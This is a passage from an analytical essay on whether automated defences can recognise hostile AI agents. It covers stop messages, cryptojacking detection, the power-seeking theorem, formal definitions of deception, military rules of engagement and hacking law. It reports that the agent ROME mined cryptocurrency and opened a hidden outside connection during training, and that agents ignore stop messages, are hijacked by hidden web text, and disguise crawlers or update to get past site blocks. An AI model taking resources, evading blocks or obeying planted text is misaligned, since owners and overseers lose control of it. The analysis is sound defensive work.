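A conditional message is attractive because only the visiting agent can compare its task with the rule. The company can't tell from its logs why a visitor came. The message would work only if agents understood the condition, applied it honestly and stopped when it was met, even if their operators had told them to continue. The results for agents instructed to ignore stop messages suggest that today's models often wouldn't stop in that case.

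An honest agent may also be mistaken about its task. The GTG-1002 spies had deceived Claude about the purpose of its work, so it could have read a condition about malicious hacking, applied it sincerely and carried on. A condition about authorization has the same problem, because the penetration tester's agent and the criminal's agent may both have been told that their work is authorized and may have no way to check whether that is true.

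A stop message's condition is easier to apply when it names a specific action. An agent can usually tell whether it is about to download the whole customer database, whatever it believes about the reason. But such a message works like an access rule that the agent enforces on itself, and the company could enforce the same rule on its own server without relying on the agent to obey.

As an interim measure, Lee and colleagues suggest placing stop messages only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. This would work reasonably well for a bulk download page that customers never use, since such a page is already close to a decoy. But on the payment page, the same message would stop a customer's agent that was about to place an order.

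## Taking computing resources as a sign of hostility

Some intruders want a machine's processors rather than its data. They usually use them to mine cryptocurrency, in which computers repeat a calculation until one finds a valid result and earns coins. Mining takes a lot of hardware and electricity, so criminals do it on other people's machines, which security researchers call cryptojacking. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) cites a count of over 300 million incidents in 2023. Some AI researchers expect highly capable agents to gather resources whatever their goals are, so taking computing resources is an obvious sign to look for in a rogue AI.

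"Taking resources" can mean at least three things, and each requires the defender to know something besides the measurement:

| Meaning | What a defender can measure | What the defender must also know |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Processor time, memory, traffic, cost | What is normal for this machine and this work |
| Use without permission | Which account started which program, and where | What the owner allowed that account to do |
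| More than the task needs | Amount used, number of machines started | What the task is and how much it requires |

Heavy use of computing resources, unauthorized use, and use beyond what a task needs can each occur without the others. A customer's agent may have permission to run slow searches on the company's server all afternoon, which uses a lot of computing. A criminal who mines cryptocurrency at low speed on one processor uses little but has no permission. An employee's agent might rent ten cloud machines for a job that would fit on one, which is more than it needs but within the account's limit of a hundred.

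### How defenders detect hijacked computing

The simplest sign is processor load, because a mining program calculates without pause. But criminals can slow their miners down. Park and colleagues ran throttled miners next to ordinary web servers and databases handling test workloads. One miner's processor use was similar to that of the ordinary programs, and another's was lower. Any load threshold that caught these miners would also have flagged the ordinary programs.

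Network destinations are a more specific sign of mining. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out pieces of the calculation and shares the earnings. A monitor can look for connections to known pools or for Stratum, a protocol that miners use to communicate with them. A web server would not ordinarily contact a mining pool. However, a miner can evade a check against a list of known pools by connecting through an unlisted relay.

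In the cloud, an intruder with stolen credentials can rent new machines at the victim's expense. The provider records each machine's type and location and the account that requested it, so a company can set an alarm for, for example, twenty expensive machines in a region it has never used. A jump in the bill is also a sign, but it appears later. The company has to compare both signs with what it normally rents, and neither shows whether the person using the account was authorized to.

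Park and colleagues' detector, CryptoGuard, examines system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. One neural network examines the pattern of calls on a whole machine. If the pattern looks suspicious, another examines individual programs over short periods. CryptoGuard then searches for further evidence, such as a schedule changed to restart the miner after someone stops it. An administrator can respond by ending the program, isolating it or blocking its connections.

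### What the error figures measure

On 123 real samples of mining malware, CryptoGuard achieved average F1 scores of 96.12% for the machine-level stage and 92.26% for the program-level stage. An F1 score combines the detection rate, D, with the precision, P:

F1 = 2DP / (D + P).

Both must be high for the score to be high. But precision depends on what share of the tested machines were mining, so the score alone isn't enough to work out how often the detector would flag harmless machines. Suppose half the machines in a test were mining and D and P were both 96.12%. The false positive rate would be about 3.9%. If only ten of 10,000 machines were mining, the same detector would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 390 others. CryptoGuard's later checks should clear many of those.

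Consumer tools perform far worse on a related task, blocking websites that mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (Tanana, 2025) tested five browser extensions on 373 such sites. The best extension blocked 101 sites, or 27%. Two others blocked six and five, and the remaining two, one of which has more than 1.5 million users, blocked none. Every site in the test was infected, so the test did not measure false positives.

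Even an error-free detector would establish only that a machine was mining. Park and colleagues note that lawful and illegal mining are hard to tell apart because mining can be legitimate. Criminals often build their malware around an existing mining tool, such as XMRig. If an owner runs XMRig with the same settings on her own server, her program behaves the same way as the criminal's.

### Heavy computing with permission

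Automatic scaling produces the same signs as a hijacked cloud account. When an online shop holds a sale, its software may rent dozens of machines within minutes and release them at night, and the bill jumps. *Recycling the World Computer*, a set of talk slides by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin, describes a more unusual arrangement, training language models on idle processors in several clouds and regions with software that tolerates the loss of machines. A program that keeps appearing on idle machines around the world and survives the loss of some of them sounds much like Vermeer's rogue AI.

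Heavy load is also a poor sign of hostility in scientific computing, where a research institute may want its machines at full load all night. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a scheduler that the research institute Ai2 designed to keep its GPUs, the processors that train AI models, fully occupied.

Factoring RSA challenge numbers is an even closer match. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The challenge numbers are public tests of how large a product people can factor. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that factoring one of them used tens of thousands of machines worldwide for a few months.

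In September 2026, two people set factoring records using AI coding agents. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260 on September 3. kjfriedo puts the work at about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a report for the Czech site Root.cz. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger number, RSA-896, with Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that Claude managed the calculation, which ran on up to 2,048 GPUs as low-priority jobs in the gaps between regular ones.

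A monitor on those machines would have recorded an AI agent starting jobs on other people's idle processors, day and night, for a calculation that none of the regular jobs needed. A careful cryptojacker would leave much the same record. The processor load would not have shown that Weis was an employee using his employer's machines, presumably with its approval.

The same calculation can be part of an attack. The Japanese summary reports that many organizations with large GPU fleets could now factor 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some old devices may still use. A criminal who factored such a key to read someone's messages would run the same software for longer on a larger number. A defender would have to find out whose key it was to recognize the attack.

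### Why most goals favor keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) gives the best-known formal argument that AI agents will seek resources. In its model, an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

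Here is a small invented example. An agent controls one rented machine. It can give the machine up for good, or it can keep the machine and settle on running either a website or a database. Only the final state matters, and the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. That makes six possible goals:

| Machine given up | Website | Database | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Give it up |
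| 3 | 1 | 2 | Give it up |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep it, run the website |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep it, run the website |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep it, run the database |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep it, run the database |

Keeping the machine is optimal for four of the six goals because of a symmetry. Keeping it leads to at least one final state that could trade places with "given up", and to another one as well. Swapping the values of "given up" and "website" turns any goal that favors giving up the machine into one that favors keeping it. Goals that favor giving it up can therefore never be in the majority, whichever three values one starts with.

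Turner and colleagues prove this for every environment in their model with the right kind of symmetry. Roughly, if the options left open by one action include a copy of those left open by another, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the rearranged goals, not counting ties. This matters for shutdown because an agent that has been switched off can't reach any other state. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying at once, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. But the paper also includes an environment in which seeking power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals) is suboptimal for most reward functions.

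The agent's choice to keep the machine is weak evidence of its goal, which limits its use as a trigger. Someone who sees the choice can rule out two of the six goals but can't tell which of the other four the agent has. Suppose the website is a copy of a bank's login page, made to steal passwords, and the database holds a hospital's appointments. An optimal agent with either goal keeps the machine, so the likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1, as it was for the criminal's and the university's scans.

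Gathering resources could still be evidence of hostility if hostile goals required more of them in practice than other goals. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it counts each rearrangement of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

### Optimal policies and trained agents

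A common objection is that the theorem concerns optimal policies, whereas real agents are the product of training. A trained agent repeats what was rewarded in training and may never consider renting another machine, even if that would help. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, a case their model doesn't cover. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but haven't proved it. They also only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

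The objection is correct that the theorem can't predict what a particular AI agent will do. But that doesn't show that gathering resources is a sign of hostility. If harmless trained agents rarely took resources they had no use for, an agent that did so would be more suspicious, but we would have to observe such agents to find out how they behave.

### ROME's unrequested mining

At least one AI agent, ROME, has taken computing resources. *Let It Flow* (2025), by ROME's developers, describes the incident. They were training ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

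The developers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. The violations recurred at irregular times across training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone outside access to the machine. None of its tasks included or required these actions.

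The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives rewards for successful attempts. They have good evidence of who started the mining but weaker evidence of why. They don't state how much ROME mined or who would have received the coins, and it isn't obvious how coins would have helped an agent whose rewards came from completing tasks. ROME therefore took resources without permission, but its case is doubtful evidence that agents do so because resources are useful for almost any goal.

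ROME wasn't hostile under the working definition, because nobody had sent it to do harm, but the firewall alert was still justified.

The firewall detected the mining by its network traffic. Processor load would probably have been a worse alarm, because sudden changes in load were part of normal operation. ROME's training system regularly moves GPUs between generating attempts and learning from them, and the platform beneath it can run tens of thousands of separate test environments at once.

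### Judging what a task needs

ROME's developers had the tasks and the training records, so they could tell that the mining was unnecessary. An outsider who saw only the traffic would have had neither. A cloud provider, for instance, can see that a customer has rented 500 machines, but it can't judge whether that is too many without knowing whether they run a small website or a weather forecast.

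Even when the task is known, it is hard to say how much computing it needs. Lu estimated that his improved software cut the computing needed for sieving, the most computationally intensive step in factoring RSA-260, to about a tenth of the best publicly known figure. Sieving took 3,813 GPU-days, so the older methods would have needed roughly 38,000. Someone who used them would have consumed about ten times as much computing as the task turned out to need, simply because their software was slower.

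Spare capacity causes a similar problem. While ROME's training system waits for a few slow attempts to finish, many of the GPUs assigned to that work are mostly idle. A shop may keep extra machines running in case of a rush, and a bank may pay for a second data center that it hopes never to use. An agent that copied itself to a second machine as a precaution could be keeping a backup, as the bank does, or preparing to survive an attempt to shut it down.

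An outsider can sometimes tell that an agent is taking more computing resources than its task needs, even without knowing the exact task. For example, an agent that claims to be comparing prices has no plausible need to start a cryptocurrency mining program on a company's server. But the company would block that program whatever the agent's task was, because it never offered visitors the use of its processors for their own calculations.

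Disabling the machine that does the mining would go much further. In ROME's case, it would have shut down the developers' own training servers.

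## Deception and hostile intent

A log can show a port scan, a stolen password or an overloaded processor, but not deception or hostile intent, which depend on what a visitor is trying to achieve. These two still seem closer to hostility than scanning or heavy computing does, because the working definition depends on whether someone means harm, and people naturally suspect a visitor that lies about itself. Both terms also have formal definitions, which make it possible to list what a defender would need to know.

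### What it means to intend an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by roughly this test: an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis intends Rufus's death because he would not have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus. He would still have planted it if it couldn't affect Sibella, so her death is a side effect.

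The exact version describes an agent by its beliefs, which are probabilities, and by its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each possible state of the world. An agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if, for at least one alternative action a′,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the value a would give it),

where EU is expected utility. Once O is guaranteed, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a. The full definition can fix several outcomes together, as long as none of them is superfluous. Without that, a Louis who wanted both people dead would intend neither death, because either one alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb.

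### A false browser name

When a browser requests a page, it also sends a line of text naming itself and its operating system, but any program can send any name. Suppose the company's server refuses crawlers that identify themselves, and it receives a request labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac.

Two quite different programs could have sent it. One is a crawler whose operator values the page at 10, expects a refusal under the crawler's real name, and spends 1 on the disguise. The other is a student's script, which sends a browser name only because the code she copied does. She also values the page at 10, but she believes the server answers everyone, and changing the name would cost her 1 in effort. These are the utilities each of them expects:

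| Choice | Crawler's operator | Student |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| True name | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| True name, with the page guaranteed | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The operator and the student leave the same line in the server's log, but only the operator uses the false name to get the page. If the server were certain to send the page under either name, he would do better to give the true one. The student would act the same way with or without that guarantee, because the student isn't trying to influence the server.

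The result also depends on which alternatives one compares. If the alternative is not visiting, both of them intend to get the page, as nearly every visitor does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

### From intention to deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarize a definition of deception that Ward and other colleagues built on this and related work. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

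- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T has a false belief that the claim is true
- S does not believe the claim

Belief is defined here by behavior, so even a server can have beliefs. T believes a claim if it acts as if it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

The disguised crawler meets all three conditions. Its operator uses the false name to get the page, the server treats the crawler as a browser and would otherwise have refused it, and the operator knows the crawler isn't a browser. The student's script fails the first condition. If the server gave every visitor the same page, the second condition would fail too, because a false name would not change the response.

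In one example game from Sahbane and colleagues, the deceiver is the side trying to avoid an attack. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making its preferred move, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. A weak player that retreats is attacked and scores 1, but if it defends, it avoids attack and scores 2. The opponent still does best to treat defending as a sign of strength, because nine players in ten are strong. A server that trusts visitors who send a browser name is in a similar position if most of those visitors are people.

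Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that detects every deceptive strategy in two such games. It does so by checking every possible situation, with full knowledge of both players' payoffs and strategies. The company would know much less about its visitor:

| What the observer must know | Needed for | Can the company know it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the sender expected the server to treat each name | Both | Not from the request |
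| What the page and the disguise were worth to the sender | Both | Not from the request |
| What else the sender could have done | Both | Partly |
| Whether the name was false, and whether the sender knew | Deception | Sometimes, from other traces |
| What the server would have done with the true name | Deception | Yes, from its own rules |

### Thieves who don't intend harm

Under a strict reading of the formal definition, many criminals would not count as intending harm. A thief who copies a customer database to sell it would do so even if no customer suffered. The customers' losses are a side effect of his plan, as Sibella's death is of Louis's.

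One could reply that taking the data is itself the harm. The verdict then depends on whether the causal model uses one variable or two for copying the data and harming the customers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same difficulty with a trolley that stops only because it hits a man on the track. Whoever diverted it intended to kill him if the model has one variable for the collision and the death, but not if it has two.

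Their separate measure of blameworthiness covers side effects. It starts with how much the agent's action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, then makes an allowance if the alternative was burdensome. If skipping a network check raised the chance of a real break-in from 1% to 30%, the developer's blameworthiness would be 0.29 before that allowance. The calculation can use the probabilities the developer should have had, just as a drunk driver's confidence doesn't excuse him.

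"Means to harm" in the working definition therefore has to include people who knowingly accept harm to get what they want, or it would miss the database thief. It can still exclude the careless developer, who is to blame but never expected harm.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites, accused the AI answer engine Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from website owners who had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, but found that it could still access their content.

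To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all crawlers and blocked Perplexity's declared ones. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, it received detailed information about their content. Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests came instead from a crawler posing as Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler.

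This pattern comes close to a real-life version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. If Cloudflare is right about who sent the requests, Perplexity used its true name where that worked and switched to the false one when a site refused it, which is deception in the formal sense. The student's script wouldn't have changed names. Cloudflare tested ChatGPT the same way, and its fetching program stopped when robots.txt excluded it or when it met a block page, although later reports on that program are less favorable.

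Perplexity called the analysis technically flawed, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity said its assistants visit websites to find what they need to answer users' questions. It also alleged that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that provides web browsing for AI agents.

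If that is true, Perplexity may have sent few or none of the disguised requests that Cloudflare counted. The objection is less convincing for the test domains, because hardly anyone else knew they existed and Perplexity could describe their contents even though they had blocked its declared crawlers.

Even if Cloudflare was right about everything, it is doubtful that Perplexity's conduct was hostile. The company wanted to answer a user's question. It may have gone against the site owners' wishes, and Amazon's lawsuit against it also concerns permission, but nothing suggests that anyone wanted to damage the sites. However, websites lose readers when an answer engine summarizes their pages, and its operator presumably knows this. A definition broad enough to include the database thief might therefore include Perplexity too, unless it specifies which losses count as harm.

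### Bots posing as agents and agents posing as people

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show that a false name reveals little about its user's purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports data from Cequence, which sells protection against bots. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. They came from criminals trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk (credential stuffing). That is about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

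In the other case, automated traffic identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites in September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, passed the second login check, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. A browser update made it distinguishable from the carrier's human customers, who took about two weeks to install the update. Almost all of the automated traffic switched within 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator ran all the browsers. Cequence rated more than 270,000 of the transactions automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

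A trigger that fired on false names would have caught the criminals, but it would also have fired on the carrier's paying customers. Privacy tools would cause more false positives. Tor Browser makes its users look alike to websites, and a virtual private network hides a user's IP address. Both can mislead a server, but people use them to avoid being tracked. Penetration testers also lie as part of their work, for example by phoning the help desk and pretending to be an employee who has forgotten her password.

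| Visitor | How it presents itself | Hostile by the working definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential-stuffing bot | A consumer AI agent | Yes |
| Customer's personal agent | A desktop browser | No |
| Disguised crawler | Chrome on a Mac | Doubtful |
| Tor user | Like every other Tor user | Not for that reason |
| Penetration tester | An employee | No |

Honesty is no better as a sign of good intentions. A criminal who sends the real name of his password-guessing tool deceives nobody.

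Deception is still a reasonable ground for a mild response. A website that admits only declared crawlers can block one for giving a false name, even if the reason for the deception is unknown.

### Hostile intent in the rules of engagement

The US military's standing rules let its forces act on hostile intent, defined as the threat of imminent force, as well as on hostile acts. Both terms include force meant to obstruct US forces in their duties. Despite its name, hostile intent in this sense is a prediction about conduct. A pilot about to bomb a ship by mistake threatens it as much as one about to do so on purpose.

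Under the 2005 rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out, commanders are to use their best judgment to identify hostile intent, based on evidence that includes intelligence, political and military circumstances, and technological capabilities. The rules for sea and air operations both include the sentence "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". An appendix on space operations has a chart of possible signs, with a warning that it isn't a "checklist". The military thus declined to write the kind of rule that an automatic trigger needs.

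Declaring a force hostile avoids the need to judge intent, because the basis for attacking it then "shifts from conduct to status" (*Operational Law Handbook 2020*, 2020). But someone still has to identify who belongs to that force.

The rules are more specific about innocent explanations. They list several that commanders should consider before firing on an aircraft, and most have a counterpart on the company's server:

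| Possibility the rules raise | A counterpart on the server |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is hard to identify | The visitor sends a false browser name |
| Civilian aircraft are present | Customers share a network address with the attacker |
| The crew doesn't know where it is | A test agent has left its sealed network |
| Hijackers control the aircraft | A criminal controls a customer's machine |

When time permits, US forces should warn anyone threatening them and give that party a chance to withdraw. They may use force in self-defense only while the threat continues. The surviving text on defending computer networks mentions steps to identify the source of a hostile act and to affect the attacker's systems and those in between "temporarily and minimally", a much weaker effect than permanently disabling a machine.

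The military also expects others to misread its own deception. If someone could interpret a plan to deceive an enemy as a sign of hostile intent, commanders must submit the plan for higher review.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had about seven minutes between the airliner's takeoff and the launch of the missiles.

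The Los Angeles Times compared the first official account, given by Admiral William Crowe, with the findings of the navy's investigation. These differences are from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*:

| | First account | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
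| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The ship's computers recorded the flight correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misread the data, and investigators thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and mistook an ordinary climb for the start of one.

The crew of the Sides, a nearby American ship, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

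Software would probably not have mistaken a climb for a dive, which supports the use of automatic triggers. But automation would not have corrected the standard of proof. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe explains that the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, and never got it. The airport served both fighters and airliners, and the crew treated every departure as hostile until something showed otherwise. A program with the same rule would have applied it faster. The airliner also didn't answer several radio warnings, but most were sent on a military frequency it couldn't receive. Similarly, a visiting program's failure to obey a stop message isn't evidence of hostile intent if the program can't read the message.

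The captain's standard reflected a change the navy made after an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier and killed 37 sailors. The change gave captains more freedom to fire first. The company is in a much easier position because it can usually shut out a threat without harming anyone, which a ship facing a missile cannot do. It can end a suspicious connection at once to protect the server and investigate afterwards.

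### Whose intent counts

An AI agent has a developer, an operator who gives it tasks, and sometimes outsiders who feed it instructions. They may want different things. In Irregular's backup experiment, the person who requested the file meant harm, but the agent was only trying to complete a download. The people behind the misdirected test agents wanted to measure a model's skill. Nobody wanted the ROME agent to mine cryptocurrency.

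The working definition counts the intent of whoever the agent acts for, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test helps to identify that person. If the criminal hadn't wanted malware on the backup server, he wouldn't have asked for the file. The same reasoning applies when someone hijacks an honest customer's agent with hidden text on a web page. The agent then acts for whoever wrote the text, and it is hostile even though its owner is not.

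Responsibility is harder to assign when many people or agents contribute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each fisherman has a low degree of blameworthiness because he can reasonably expect the others to overfish regardless of what he does, but the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. They leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. A trigger that scores visitors one at a time faces a similar problem when an attacker gives a hundred agents one harmless-looking step each.

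Taken literally, the working definition also excludes Vermeer's rogue AI, because no person sent it. This is a serious gap, since a rogue AI is the main reason anyone has proposed a hunter/killer. Counting the model's own aims could close it. Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention by behavior alone, so one can apply their definitions to a model without deciding whether it has a mind. Applying them means asking whether the model would still have taken over a server if doing so had gained it nothing. A developer can investigate this by running copies of the model in altered environments, but the company can't, because it encounters the model only once.

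Asking an agent what it is doing doesn't settle whether it is hostile, because an agent can be wrong about this, as Claude was in the misdirected tests and in the GTG-1002 campaign. An operator can also tell an agent what to answer. If thieves' agents and customers' agents all reply that they are comparing prices, the reply has a likelihood ratio of 1. An admission is more informative, because few harmless agents would report that their task is to steal a customer database. The company should take such an answer seriously.

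### Inferring intent from a long record

Intent can sometimes be inferred from behavior, without the criminals' testimony. Any single failed login could have an innocent explanation, but it is very hard to think of one that covers 414,210 failed visits to a sign-in page.

Weak evidence adds up quickly when it all supports the same conclusion. Suppose that 1% of the company's visitors are thieves, and that a thief is twice as likely as a customer to make each of a visitor's requests. If the requests are independent, ten of them give a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The odds that the visitor is a thief rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. Requests in a real session depend on one another, so the odds would normally rise more slowly.

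Cequence advises judging a visitor by its whole session and ignoring its name. At one consumer brand, its behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had looked too harmless to set off conventional bot detection. Pogorelec doesn't report how many real customers the analysis blocked. Cequence treats a visitor as abusive if it goes only to the sign-in page and every login fails, but this would include a customer's agent with an outdated password. The number of different accounts a visitor tries would be a better criterion, because the customer's agent would try only one.

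A defender can also learn about intent by changing what it offers, as Cloudflare did when it blocked the declared crawlers. The company could put two fake files on a decoy server, one labeled customer records and the other solutions to a hacking exercise. An intruder that copied only the solutions would probably have come from a failed test like OpenAI's. This would work only until spies learned about it and began to copy the solutions as well.

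All these methods take time. By the tenth request a thief may already have the database, and an attacker can spread requests over many sessions so that no session is long enough to judge. A long record is therefore more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for stopping an attack in progress.

A defender can't tell from a long record whether a visitor has permission, because a penetration tester hired to try stolen passwords could produce the same week of failed logins as an attacker.

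## Authorization and agent credentials

A contract with the company separates a penetration tester from a criminal. It normally names the machines the tester may attack, the permitted methods and the dates. These terms do not appear in the tester's traffic, so a trigger can account for them only if someone has copied them into a list that software can check, or if visitors present some proof of who they are.

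Computer crime law also depends on permission, and courts have spent decades working out what counts as having it.

### Unauthorized access in US and UK law

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how courts have narrowed the statute to actual intrusions.

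The leading case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His department let him use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he had valid access to the database. The Court compared the test for access to whether a gate is up or down. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off-limits to him, not by using permitted ones for an improper purpose.

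Software can apply this test more easily than the working definition of hostility, because the test does not depend on purpose. A company's server stores a list of which accounts may open which folders, and it can record every attempt to open the others. But an employee who sells customer records that he is allowed to read passes the test. A thief who uses a stolen password breaks the law, but the server lets him in and records an ordinary login. The Court also did not decide whether a written policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier.

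The CFAA may not require permission at all where nothing restricts access. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. By that reasoning, the university's scanner probably doesn't violate the CFAA either, although the company never agreed to the scan. However, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

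Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to use a computer to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Permission has to come from someone entitled to control that access. The developers of the misdirected test agents believed their network was sealed, so they presumably lacked the knowledge that the British act requires and the intention that the CFAA requires, but a victim's server can't check what they believed.

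Security researchers who look for flaws without being asked have limited legal protection. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning work that aims to find or fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a civil suit. The British act had no defense for such research as of December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government wanted to create one. A test of good faith suits prosecutors, who can read a researcher's notes and emails months later, but a trigger has to be evaluated within minutes from the log alone.

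### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A shopper may let an AI agent use her account even though the shop forbids it. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) asks whether the company that makes the agent has committed a federal hacking crime. The question arose in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarizes Amazon's complaint. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and Perplexity declined to add labels that would let Amazon recognize the assistant's requests. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to get around it. A program that enters password-protected accounts and is updated to evade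 a block would set off many behavioral triggers, even though the account holders had asked it to enter their accounts.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to FindLaw, the district court reasoned that Perplexity had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorization. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold that month and vacated it on August 4.

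Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

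The court therefore decided who had accessed Amazon's site but not whose permission counts, a distinction ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also draws. The court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

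Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store were told that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

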